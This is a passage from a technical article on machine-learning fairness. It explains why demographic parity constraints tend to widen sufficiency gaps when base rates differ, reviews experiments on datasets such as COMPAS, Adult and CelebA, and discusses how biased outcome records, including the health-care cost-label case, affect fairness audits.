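Under exact parity the last term is zero, so at least one group has an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* shows that a classifier can reach the bound. If everyone in one group has a positive outcome and nobody in the other does, a constant prediction satisfies parity but is wrong about everyone in one group and right about everyone in the other. Partial parity weakens the bound. If the lender approved 40% of Group 1 and 32% of Group 2, the minimum sum of the two error rates would fall from 0.18 to 0.10.

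A less accurate model does not necessarily have a larger sufficiency gap. Liu and colleagues' theorem only caps the gap, and the cap rises with the model's distance from the best score. The lender's shift at λ = 1 adds 0.0052 to the squared error, which raises the cap from zero to 0.29. The gap is still zero, because Group 1's scores are now 0.728 and 0.128 and Group 2's are 0.872 and 0.272. No score occurs in both groups, so knowing a person's group adds no information beyond the score. However, the scores are no longer calibrated, because the repayment rate is 80% both for people who score 0.728 and for those who score 0.872.

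### Partial parity has no fixed direction

Most penalties reduce disparity without eliminating it, so the identity for identical score distributions does not apply. A more general one uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when they are independent. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) defines the degree of violation of each criterion in this way: I(R; A) for demographic parity, I(R; A | Y) for separation and I(Y; A | R) for sufficiency. An identity in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) connects the three:

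sufficiency violation = I(A; Y) + separation violation − parity violation

I(A; Y) measures how much information group membership provides about the outcome, and changing the model cannot change it. For the lender, it is 0.024 bits.

| Violation, in bits | Original rule | 35% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.073 | 0 |
| Separation | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 0.031 |

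If a penalty reduced the parity violation while leaving the separation violation unchanged, the sufficiency violation would rise by the same amount. In practice, separation usually changes too. Sufficiency gets worse if separation improves by less than parity does, as in the table, and gets better if separation improves by more. The direction is fixed only in special cases, such as when separation holds throughout. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) shows that in this case every reduction in the parity violation produces an equal increase in the sufficiency violation.

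A penalty can bring a model closer to both demographic parity and sufficiency when it stops the model from relying on a misleading cue. Suppose half of the 200 people in Group 2 who should score high live in a neighbourhood where defaults used to be common but no longer are, and the lender's model wrongly gives these 100 people low scores. The lender approves 500 people in Group 1 and 100 in Group 2. PPV is 0.80 in both groups, but the false omission rate is 0.20 in Group 1 and 0.27 in Group 2, so the sufficiency gap is 0.03. A mild penalty (a small λ) might stop the model from using neighbourhood. Approvals in Group 2 would then rise to 200, the selection-rate gap would fall from 0.40 to 0.30, and the sufficiency gap would fall to zero. A stronger penalty (a larger λ) that pushed the lender to approve 35% of each group would raise the sufficiency gap to 0.20.

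Shui and colleagues warn only that methods built for parity may fail to improve sufficiency or may make it worse. In the experiments in *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024), adversarial reweighting widened the sufficiency gap on two datasets and narrowed it on two others.

### When removing group information helps

The neighbourhood example depends on the cue having predicted defaults in the past but no longer doing so. If it had still predicted them, unconstrained training would have been right to use it. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They divide the inputs into features caused by the underlying condition, such as a skin lesion, and features caused by group membership, such as skin colour. They call a dataset biased if the group features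 help to predict the recorded outcome even when the condition features are known.

Here, removing group information is *effective* if an unconstrained model would have encoded that information, which happens only if the training data are biased. Removal is *harmless* if it loses nothing useful for predicting outcomes in the test data, which requires the test data to be unbiased. Removal therefore cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution, as they do in the usual benchmark, which randomly splits one dataset into training and test sets.

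Jones and colleagues tested an adversarial method for removing group information from models, using 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans. They biased one group's training data by removing examples, corrupting images or corrupting labels, then tested the models on unaltered data. The method improved accuracy for the affected group only when the image corruption mixed signs of disease with signs of group membership and the group was easy to identify from the images. When the group was hard to identify, the method often reduced accuracy substantially, perhaps because it also removed features needed for diagnosis. It brought little benefit when the bias consisted of different disease rates in the training data, which is the situation closest to a difference in base rates.

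The study measured accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence that the sufficiency gap could be smaller. Parikh and colleagues suggest a related explanation for reports that removing group information improves fairness: most methods remove only part of it, and a weak penalty may discourage a model from using more than it needs to predict accurately.

### When the sufficiency gap should rise

These mechanisms lead to three testable predictions. The sufficiency gap should rise most when base rates differ widely, because the difference in base rates sets the minimum sufficiency gap under full parity. The rise should be larger when the unconstrained model starts near sufficiency, because the penalty then has little existing violation to correct. It should also grow with the strength of the penalty, measured by the fall in the selection-rate gap and not by λ alone, because a penalty on average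 scores can narrow the gap in those averages without changing any decisions.

The penalty is most likely to reduce the sufficiency gap when base rates are similar and the unconstrained model has a large gap, especially if the model relies on a cue that no longer predicts outcomes in the test data. Here a mild penalty may narrow the gap before a stronger one widens it, so reporting only one value of λ could hide the turning point. Very strong penalties can make a model give nearly everyone the same decision. If it selects only a handful of people in one group, that group's PPV may change sharply by chance.

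## What experiments have measured

Three studies have trained classifiers on the same data with and without a parity method and published enough results to compare their sufficiency gaps. Of the 15 comparisons, the gap was larger with the parity method in 11 and smaller in four, with changes from −0.05 to +0.17.

| Task | Parity method | Gap, unconstrained | Gap, parity method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
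| *Shui and colleagues* | | | | |
| Toxic comments | Adversary | 0.173 ± 0.008 | 0.291 ± 0.006 | +0.118 |
| Toxic comments | Fair Mixup | 0.173 ± 0.008 | 0.343 ± 0.022 | +0.170 |
| CelebA, attractiveness | Adversary | 0.210 ± 0.022 | 0.165 ± 0.028 | −0.045 |
| CelebA, attractiveness | Fair Mixup | 0.210 ± 0.022 | 0.160 ± 0.010 | −0.050 |
| *Zhao and colleagues* | | | | |
| Toxic comments | Reweighting | 0.173 ± 0.008 | 0.128 ± 0.097 | −0.045 |
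| CelebA, hair colour | Reweighting | 0.210 ± 0.094 | 0.197 ± 0.007 | −0.013 |
| Adult | Reweighting | 0.160 ± 0.007 | 0.230 ± 0.014 | +0.070 |
| COMPAS | Reweighting | 0.276 ± 0.094 | 0.285 ± 0.018 | +0.009 |
| *Parikh and colleagues* | | | | |
| Adult | Matched representations | 0.115 | 0.265 | +0.150 |
| Dutch census | Matched representations | 0.275 | 0.420 | +0.145 |
| Communities and Crime | Matched representations | 0.400 | 0.510 | +0.110 |
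| Taiwan credit | Matched representations | 0.125 | 0.160 | +0.035 |
| COMPAS | Matched representations | 0.190 | 0.255 | +0.065 |
| X-rays, edema | Matched representations | 0.050 | 0.110 | +0.060 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly | Matched representations | 0.055 | 0.100 | +0.045 |

The first two studies averaged five runs per method, and the ± figures come from their papers. Parikh and colleagues averaged three runs and reported the PPV and NPV differences separately, so each of their gaps in the table is the average of those two differences.

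### Toxic comments and celebrity faces

Shui and colleagues ran the first of these tests in 2022, comparing unconstrained training to adversarial training and Fair Mixup. One task was to predict whether an online comment was toxic, meaning that at least one annotator had marked it as toxic. The groups were comments tagged with a Black identity and comments tagged with an Asian identity. A small neural network made the predictions from numerical summaries of the text.

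Both parity methods widened the gap far beyond the variation between runs, and Fair Mixup almost doubled it. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.8% without a penalty to 76.0% with the adversary and 75.8% with Fair Mixup, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the wider gap. Shui and colleagues also tried a decision tree built for parity, which had a gap of 0.397. But the tree classified only about 60% of comments correctly, so poor prediction may explain much of its gap.

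The second task used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The model predicted whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive", and the groups were men and women. On this task, both parity methods narrowed the sufficiency gap. Shui and colleagues write that the methods "did not effectively improve" sufficiency on these photographs, which understates the improvement they measured. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, both reductions are too large to be explained by chance variation in training.

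They attribute the failures of parity methods to different outcome distributions in the two groups. That cannot be the full explanation, because the correlation between group and outcome is at least as strong for the faces (−0.35) as for the comments (0.30). A likelier reason is that the penalties stopped well short of parity on CelebA. If about half the faces have the "attractive" label, a correlation of −0.35 implies a base-rate gap of at least 0.35. A model that selected the same share of each sex, between 40% and 60%, would then have a sufficiency gap of at least 0.29, whereas both models ended with gaps near 0.16.

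This would fit the case where a mild penalty steers a model away from a misleading cue. The unconstrained model started with a large gap, and accuracy rose slightly under both penalties, from 78.0% to 78.5% and 79.2%, although those differences are within the noise. Selection rates would show whether this explanation is right, but the results tables contain only accuracy and the sufficiency gap.

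### Grades and incomes

Shui and colleagues also ran experiments on two regression tasks, in which the outcome is a number. In one, they predicted the grade averages of about 20,000 law students, grouped as white and non-white. In the other, they predicted the incomes of about 7,000 people in a US survey, grouped by sex.

Predictive values do not exist for such outcomes, so these tasks needed another measure. It is based on the share of people with predicted values at or below a cut-off whose actual values are also at or below it. The measure is the difference between the two groups' shares, averaged over 33 cut-offs.

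On the law data, the sufficiency gap rose from 0.160 to 0.188 with the adversary and to 0.172 with Fair Mixup. On the income data, it went from 0.246 to 0.252 with the adversary and stayed at 0.246 with Fair Mixup, which is no measurable change given error bars of about 0.02. Prediction error increased on both datasets.

These figures may understate the effect of parity on sufficiency. The measure pools everyone below a cut-off, so it can be above zero even if each predicted value is equally reliable in both groups, just as thresholding a calibrated score can produce unequal predictive values. Some of the 0.160 for the unconstrained model could therefore come from the groups' different mixes of predictions. Under full parity the mixes are identical, so the whole figure comes from unequal reliability.

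### One clear rise out of four

Zhao and colleagues included adversarial reweighting as a comparison in their 2024 paper on a different reweighting method. They used the toxic comments again, CelebA with a new task (classifying hair as blond or dark), Adult with men and women as the groups, and COMPAS with African American and Caucasian defendants.

They conclude that the parity method is incompatible with sufficiency because it tends to raise the gap above that of unconstrained training. Their tables support this only on Adult, where the gap rose by 0.070, several times the error bars. On COMPAS it rose by 0.009, but the unconstrained figure has an error bar of 0.094. On the other two datasets the gap fell by less than the error bars, so these results are best read as no detectable change. The hair-colour results are noisy because blond men make up less than 1% of the training photographs,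 and the men's PPV depends on the few whom the model labels blond.

A larger concern is that three of the four unconstrained gaps match figures in Shui and colleagues' paper. The toxic-comments result has the same accuracy, gap and error bars, so it was probably carried over. The CelebA gap is 0.210 in both papers, although the tasks differ and the accuracies are 95.6% and 78.0%. The Adult gap of 0.160 ± 0.007 matches the regression figure for law students, including the error bar. These matches may be coincidences, but Adult is the only dataset with a clear rise, and the size of that rise depends on the starting figure.

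The null results are not strong evidence against the theory either, because reweighting can leave selection rates in the real population unchanged. As in the earlier study, the results tables omit selection rates.

### Seven tasks close to full parity

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues published the strongest test so far. They searched for a method that actually removed group information, then checked each model's selection rates, which show how much parity it achieved.

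Five of the tasks use tabular data. Three of these are to predict high income (Adult), high-level occupation (a Dutch census) and credit default (Taiwan), with people grouped by sex. The fourth is to predict a new offence within two years, with people grouped by race (COMPAS). The fifth is to predict whether a community's violent crime rate is above the median, with communities grouped by whether their Black population share is below the median. The other two tasks are to detect edema (excess fluid) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in chest X-rays of men and women, with about 35,000 test images each.

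The main comparison is between unconstrained training and Fair Normalizing Flows, a method that changes a model's internal representation so that both groups have nearly the same distribution. With Fair Normalizing Flows at its strongest setting, the difference in selection rates between groups was 0.05 or less on every task, compared with 0.07 to 0.43 under unconstrained training.

The difference in PPV rose on all seven tasks. It went from 0.18 to 0.49 on Adult and from 0.27 to 0.63 on the Dutch census, where predictions of a high-level job were then correct 63 percentage points more often for one sex than for the other. (The paper's text reports increases on four of the five tabular datasets, but its main table also shows one on COMPAS, from 0.23 to 0.33.) The difference in NPV fell on three tasks and rose on four, by at most 0.07. Because PPV changed more than NPV, the sufficiency gap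 rose on all seven tasks.

Each method had only three runs, but on each of the five tabular datasets, every parity run had a larger PPV difference than every unconstrained run. The crime data provide the weakest evidence of the five because the test set has only 400 communities.

Much of this result was inevitable once the method achieved parity. Under parity, the PPV and FOR differences, weighted by the shares selected and rejected, must average to the base-rate gap. In the Dutch training data, the base rates are 0.20 for women and 0.62 for men, a gap of 0.42. If the model selects half of each sex, the PPV and NPV differences of 0.63 and 0.21 average exactly 0.42. The unconstrained model's gap of 0.275 could not have persisted under parity. The experiment adds a measurement of the effect's size and evidence that a trained network does not find an unforeseen way to avoid it.

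Lost accuracy could also explain the rise in the sufficiency gap. The method greatly reduced the tabular models' AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). On the Dutch data it fell from 0.90 to 0.71. A weak model can have unequal predictive values for reasons unrelated to parity, so Parikh and colleagues also aligned the Dutch scores directly, without changing the representation. AUROC then fell only to 0.81, and selection rates were less than a percentage point apart. PPV differed by 0.55 and NPV by 0.35, giving a sufficiency gap of 0.45, slightly more than the less accurate model's 0.42. On the X-rays, the gap roughly doubled although AUROC fell by only 0.01. Parity itself therefore seems to cause most of the rise.

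### The effect of deleting positive cases

To study large base-rate gaps, Parikh and colleagues deleted half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate, in both the training and test data. In the X-ray tasks, that group was women. The main results therefore describe altered datasets, some of them drastically different from the originals.

| Dataset | Original base rates | After deletion |
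|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.11, 0.30 | 0.06, 0.31 |
| Dutch census | 0.33, 0.63 | 0.20, 0.62 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.27, 0.71 | 0.15, 0.69 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.21, 0.24 | 0.12, 0.25 |
| COMPAS | 0.39, 0.52 | 0.24, 0.54 |

Deletion also violates sufficiency before any penalty is applied. Suppose 100 people in each group have the same score and 60 of them have positive outcomes. Deleting half of the positives in one group leaves that group with 30 positives among 70 people, or 43%, compared with 60% in the other group. A model can correct for this only if its inputs reveal which group a person belongs to, and these models did not receive the group as an input.

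The results support this. On Adult and the X-rays, a person's sex could be predicted almost perfectly from the unconstrained models' representations, and the errors in the groups' average scores differed by at most 0.02. On the other four datasets, where the group was harder to infer, they differed by 0.08 to 0.23. The deletion therefore partly caused the starting gaps on those four. Adult and the X-rays show more clearly how parity affects a model that starts out well calibrated.

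Parikh and colleagues repeated the tabular experiments with the original base rates, with equalized base rates, and with three-quarters of the positives deleted. The PPV difference grew with the base-rate gap for every method, including unconstrained training. On COMPAS, the unconstrained model had a PPV difference of 0.04 with equal base rates and 0.23 after half the positives were deleted. For the parity model on the same dataset, deleting three-quarters of the positives instead of half raised the difference from 0.33 to 0.50.

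In the Dutch census data, the effect does not depend on deletion. With the original base rates, the parity model's PPV difference was 0.46. The unconstrained model's was 0.27 after deletion and, given the trend, should be smaller without it, so parity must have added roughly 0.2 or more on the unaltered data. But the Dutch census has a large natural base-rate gap of 0.30. For Taiwan credit the natural gap is 0.03, so the rise in the main comparison is weak evidence of what a parity method would do to the original dataset.

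Parikh and colleagues also found that models trained for parity can lose it when base rates change. Models trained for parity on data with equal base rates had group selection rates 0.02 apart. On test data with three-quarters of one group's positives deleted, the same models' selection rates were 0.19 apart. A lender that trained for parity in one year could lose it the next if defaults became more common in one group.

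### What happens to calibration

Predictive values depend on the threshold, so it helps to look at the scores as well. Parikh and colleagues subtract each group's average score from its average outcome, then compute the difference between the groups' results. Under full parity, the average scores are equal, so this difference equals the base-rate gap.

Imposing demographic parity raised the calibration gap between groups to close to the difference in their base rates. On the Dutch data, the calibration gap rose from 0.22 to 0.44, compared with a base-rate gap of 0.42. On Adult, it rose from 0.02 to 0.23, compared with a base-rate gap of 0.25. On the two X-ray tasks, it rose from 0.01 to 0.10 and 0.07, and the base rates in the test images differ by 0.10 and 0.08. In Adult, women's average score ended up 12 percentage points above the share of women who had a high income, while men's ended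 up 11 points below the share of men who did.

The scores also became less informative within the disadvantaged group. Parikh and colleagues fitted a line relating each group's scores to its actual outcomes, both on a log-odds scale. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0 means no relation. Among women in the Adult dataset, the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.06. The penalty raised women's scores on average but removed almost all the information that distinguished women with high incomes from the rest.

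Parikh and colleagues trained the X-ray models with three penalty strengths, so their results also show the effect of partial parity. For edema, the selection-rate difference fell from 0.147 without a penalty to 0.132, 0.070 and 0.009, while the calibration difference rose from 0.013 to 0.018, 0.062 and 0.101. Cardiomegaly followed the same pattern. Even the mildest penalty did not improve calibration between the sexes, as one would expect of models that had almost no calibration gap to begin with. These results don't show what a mild penalty does to a model that starts far from sufficiency, as the one for CelebA faces did.

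*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) provides independent evidence from medical records, on tasks such as predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Models trained without a penalty tended to be well calibrated in every group, with small differences between groups, as Liu and colleagues' theorem would suggest. A parity penalty typically brought each group's distribution of predictions, and its average, closest to that of the whole population. Where the groups' outcome rates differ, equal average predictions must be too high for one group or too low for another. The study therefore supports the claim that parity penalties can damage calibration, but it is weaker evidence about how large the damage is.

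### How much weight the results can bear

The before-and-after comparisons use eight datasets, several of which are old benchmarks that fairness researchers often reuse. Toxic comments, CelebA, Adult and COMPAS each appear in two of the studies. Repeating a run with a new random seed measures how much training varies on one dataset, not how much results would vary across lenders, hospitals or courts, so 11 rises out of 15 is not an estimate of how often parity methods widen the gap in practice.

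Two studies of the COMPAS data found different sufficiency gaps for unconstrained models. Zhao and colleagues measured a gap of 0.276 with the original base rates, while Parikh and colleagues measured 0.190 after more than doubling the base-rate gap. A parity method has less room to make sufficiency worse when the unconstrained model starts as far from it as Zhao and colleagues' did.

In both earlier studies, the researchers were promoting a new method for sufficiency and used the parity methods for contrast. Shui and colleagues say they chose theirs to demonstrate the incompatibility. Such researchers have little reason to tune a competing method carefully, and a badly tuned penalty could exaggerate the gap. This is less of a concern for Zhao and colleagues, because several of them had developed the reweighting method they were criticising. Parikh and colleagues were arguing against removing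 group information, though they weren't promoting a competing algorithm. Their main table uses the strongest penalty, but they report that weaker settings gave a better balance between accuracy and parity.

None of the methods removed group information completely. In Parikh and colleagues' main experiments, a second model could still recover the group from the tabular representations with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58, and sex from the X-ray representations with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64. This has little effect on their conclusion, since selection rates were almost equal anyway. Incomplete removal is a bigger concern for adversarial training, because sex remained recoverable with an AUROC of about 0.95 when they tried a common adversarial method on the X-rays. Shui and colleagues used a different adversary, but it may also have left much of the group information in place, in which case their results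 would show the effect of moving only partway towards parity.

The choice of threshold affects the measurements too. Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which for Adult meant selecting anyone with a score above about 0.2. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the parity models for Adult, Taiwan credit and COMPAS selected very few people. Selection rates then look equal because they are close to zero, and PPV is calculated from a handful of cases.

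Experiments provide good evidence that nearly equalising selection rates widens the sufficiency gap when base rates differ greatly between groups, and that the increase can exceed 0.1. The evidence is limited and mixed for the milder penalties a company might use, applied to data with its original base rates. Better evidence would require training models at several penalty strengths on unaltered data and reporting selection rates, PPV and NPV at each strength.

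## Whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted

The sufficiency gaps in those experiments all depend on recorded outcomes, some of which are open to doubt. Annotators decided which comments were toxic and which faces were attractive, and in the COMPAS data a new arrest counts as a new crime. If errors in the records are more common for one group, a test of sufficiency can show a violation that does not exist or miss one that does. A test of demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use outcomes. People who trust the records tend to see parity as a distortion of accurate predictions, while people who distrust them worry that a model will pass a sufficiency test by repeating the errors in the records.

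### When the records are wrong

Suppose each of the lender's two groups of past borrowers has 500 high scorers, of whom 400 actually repaid, and 500 low scorers, of whom 100 repaid. The firm that collects Group 2's payments keeps poor accounts, so only 64% of the group's repayments reach the lender's records, and the rest appear as defaults. The lender selects high scorers.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, true | Group 2, recorded |
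|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers who repaid | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 256 of 500 |
| Low scorers who repaid | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 64 of 500 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.512 |
| FOR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.128 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The rule satisfies both parity and sufficiency, but an auditor working from the records would report a sufficiency gap of ½ (0.288 + 0.072) = 0.18. The lender had the same gap earlier, when its records were accurate, the base rates were 0.50 and 0.32, and it approved half of each group. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the size of the gap which situation the lender is in.

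The lost repayments multiply Group 2's PPV and FOR by 0.64. Its true positive rate does not change, because the firm loses the same share of repayments from high and low scorers, but its false positive rate rises, so separation also appears to fail. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) proves that demographic parity and equal true positive rates are more robust to labelling errors in a disadvantaged group than equal false positive rates or equalized odds. Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, which is one reason *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses it to combine many annotators' judgements when nobody knows the correct label.

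Errors can also hide a violation. In the lender's original table, PPV is 0.80 and FOR is 0.20 in both groups. If those records contained only 80% of Group 2's repayments, all 200 of its high scorers and 200 of its 800 low scorers would have repaid. Group 2's true PPV would be 1.00 and its true FOR 0.25, so the true sufficiency gap would be 0.125, although the recorded gap is zero.

New diagnostic criteria can change recorded outcomes without any change in the patients' health. Parikh and colleagues mention new criteria that fit one group better than the old ones did. If doctors adopted such criteria, a model applied to the same patients would have the same selection rates as before, but its measured predictive values would change.

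### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known real case comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and primary-care appointments. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one at a large academic hospital. The algorithm calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

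The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The disparity arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues point to possible reasons for the lower costs, such as poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust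 of the health system, and discrimination.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably raise it less, because the simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which is not available to an algorithm in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

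| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Even the count of chronic conditions is imperfect. It depends on doctors' diagnoses, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so it may understate their illness. However, the laboratory results support the same conclusion.

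Supporters of sufficiency can cite the study because patients with the same score were not equally ill. Shui and colleagues cite it to show the harm of neglecting sufficiency. But the score roughly satisfied sufficiency when checked against its own training label, cost, so a method that enforced sufficiency on the cost data would have had almost nothing to correct. Critics can therefore cite the same study as evidence that a model can satisfy sufficiency by reproducing unequal treatment.

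The study does not support demographic parity as the remedy, however. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, so equal selection rates would have reduced their share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 11.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues say that removing racial information from the predictors is unnecessary and that developers should change the label. The manufacturer confirmed the disparity among 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. The new label reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

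### When a constraint can correct the labels

Developers do not always have a better label to switch to. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that a model may have to be trained on biased records even though the goal is to predict unbiased outcomes. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked whether a fairness constraint could compensate for this bias.

In their model, the best possible classifier selects the same share of each group and misclassifies the same share, η, of each, with its errors spread evenly. The true base rates are therefore equal. The disadvantaged group is a share r of the population. The records wrongly show a share ν of its positives as negatives, and they may also omit some of its members.

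The lender's two identical groups fit this model, with η = 0.2 and r = 0.5. When 64% of Group 2's repayments are recorded, 51% of its high scorers appear to repay, so a classifier trained to minimise recorded errors still selects them. If only 60% were recorded, 48% would appear to repay, and the classifier would reject everyone in Group 2. This would avoid 20 recorded errors, but the lender would turn away 400 high scorers who repay.

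Blum and Stangl prove that a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, can prevent this. The best rule still satisfies the constraint on the faulty records, since the true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups. A model that rejected all of Group 2 would have to reject all of Group 1 as well, adding 300 recorded errors there. If nobody is missing from the data, their conditions for recovering the best rule reduce to

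1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η)

For the lender, this holds as long as more than a quarter of Group 2's repayments reach the records.

Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity is inadequate for this purpose, but their counterexample involves people missing from the data. Suppose the lender's data omit half of Group 2's repayers. Group 2 then has 300 high scorers and 450 low scorers in the data, so the best rule selects 40% of its recorded members and 50% of Group 1. A parity constraint would exclude that rule. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if a dataset under-represents the positives of only one group, even the true model will usually show a parity gap on that dataset.

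Mislabelling is different because it leaves everyone in the data, so the best rule still selects half of each group. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) derived an exact condition for parity to recover the best rule. When no records are missing, this condition reduces to the same inequality as for equal opportunity. Parity can do better than equal opportunity if the errors are uneven. If all 180 repayments missing from the table above belonged to high scorers, Group 2's recorded true positive rate would fall to 0.69. Equal opportunity would then exclude the best rule, but parity would still allow it.

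A parity constraint can therefore make a model more accurate, and can produce a rule that satisfies sufficiency even though it appears to violate it. But the theorems assume that the true base rates are equal, which is usually the question in dispute. When the lender's original records were accurate, imposing parity lowered accuracy by nine percentage points.

### Arrests as a record of crime

Obermeyer and colleagues note that measured crime partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups. Blum and Stangl cite evidence that arrest rates for some alleged crimes differ widely between groups that commit them about equally often.

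In the COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rates are 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants. If the true rates were equal and police made no wrongful arrests, the recorded difference would mean that police caught white reoffenders only 77% as often as Black ones. A score that was equally reliable for predicting arrests would then be too lenient towards white defendants. For example, if police caught every Black reoffender and 60% of each group were rearrested at a certain score, the true reoffending rates at that score would be 60% for Black defendants and 78% for white defendants. Policing would have to be this unequal to explain the whole difference, and arrest data alone cannot show whether it was.

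Unequal suspicion may also have contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The model it used to choose whom to audit rated people without Dutch nationality as riskier. Favier and colleagues report that the training data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same conduct. If so, the data contained too few Dutch fraudsters, and a model that fitted the data well would still have been wrong about the population.

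### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call the lack of outcomes for rejected applicants the selective labels problem. Courts face it too, because they cannot learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose the lender applies its original rule to new applicants like those in the first table. Its records will cover 500 borrowers in Group 1 and 200 in Group 2, and 80% of the borrowers in each group will have repaid. The recorded base rates will be equal, although the base rates among all applicants are 0.50 and 0.32. Someone who saw only these records might conclude that parity and sufficiency do not conflict.

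Past approvals can also bias a model's estimates if they were based on information that the data omit. Suppose loan officers approved 100 of Group 2's 800 low scorers because the officers knew them personally, and 50 repaid. A model trained on those loans would estimate that half of Group 2's low scorers repay, when the true share is a fifth. The model might satisfy sufficiency among approved borrowers but not among all applicants.

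### Evidence that could settle a case

An analyst can seldom tell from the records alone how wrong they are. Favier and colleagues show that many different patterns of error can produce the same biased data, so choosing a correction requires outside information or assumptions. But the data can sometimes rule out an explanation. In the lender's original table, 80% of Group 2's high scorers have a recorded repayment. Suppose the records miss the same share of repayments at every score. Since the true repayment rate among high scorers can't exceed 100%, the records must contain at least 80% of the group's repayments. The group's recorded base rate is 0.32, so its true base rate is at most 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40. Lost repayments of this kind therefore cannot explain the whole difference from Group 1's 0.50.

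A direct audit would be more informative. In the example with 64% of repayments recorded, Group 2 has 680 recorded defaults, of which 180 are really repayments. An auditor who checked a random 100 of them against bank statements would expect to find about 26 errors, and none in a similar sample from Group 1. Confidential surveys of victims or offenders can measure crime without relying on arrests, though people may misremember or lie.

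If the organisation has predicted the wrong thing, as in the health-care case, auditors need a better outcome measure. They should take people with the same score and compare them on several outcomes that matter to the decision, including some the developers did not use in training. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer calls for developers to run basic audits before their products reach patients.

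To estimate missing outcomes, the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay. With 400 such loans in each group and a true repayment rate of 20%, it could estimate the difference between the groups' false omission rates to within about 5.5 percentage points, but about 640 of the 800 borrowers would default. Courts could hardly release dangerous defendants at random, but where cases are randomly assigned to judges, researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones. Neither method corrects errors in the recorded outcomes.

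### Accurate records of an unjust difference

An audit may also confirm that a difference is real. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.20 for White patients. Injustice may have caused part of this difference, but using a label that records it accurately directs more care to Black patients. In lending, accurate records can work against the disadvantaged group. If past discrimination explains Group 2's defaults, correcting the payment records will not change its base rate of 0.32.

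Favier and colleagues' approach can blur this distinction because it treats the data as a distorted view of an underlying "fair world". If the distortion is a recording error, the fair world is the actual one, and borrowers whom a corrected model approves will repay as predicted. If the distortion is an unjust distribution of income, the fair world does not yet exist, and a lender that predicts repayment as if it existed will approve people who cannot afford the loans. Even with better records, the lender would still have to decide whether to lend to some of them anyway.

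Both causes can be present at once. If the lender's original records contained only 80% of Group 2's repayments, correcting them would raise the group's base rate from 0.32 to 0.40 and reduce the difference between the groups from 0.18 to 0.10. The smallest possible sufficiency gap when the lender approves half of each group would also fall from 0.18 to 0.10. The remaining 0.10 would reflect a real difference in repayment.

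## How to meet sufficiency, and what it costs

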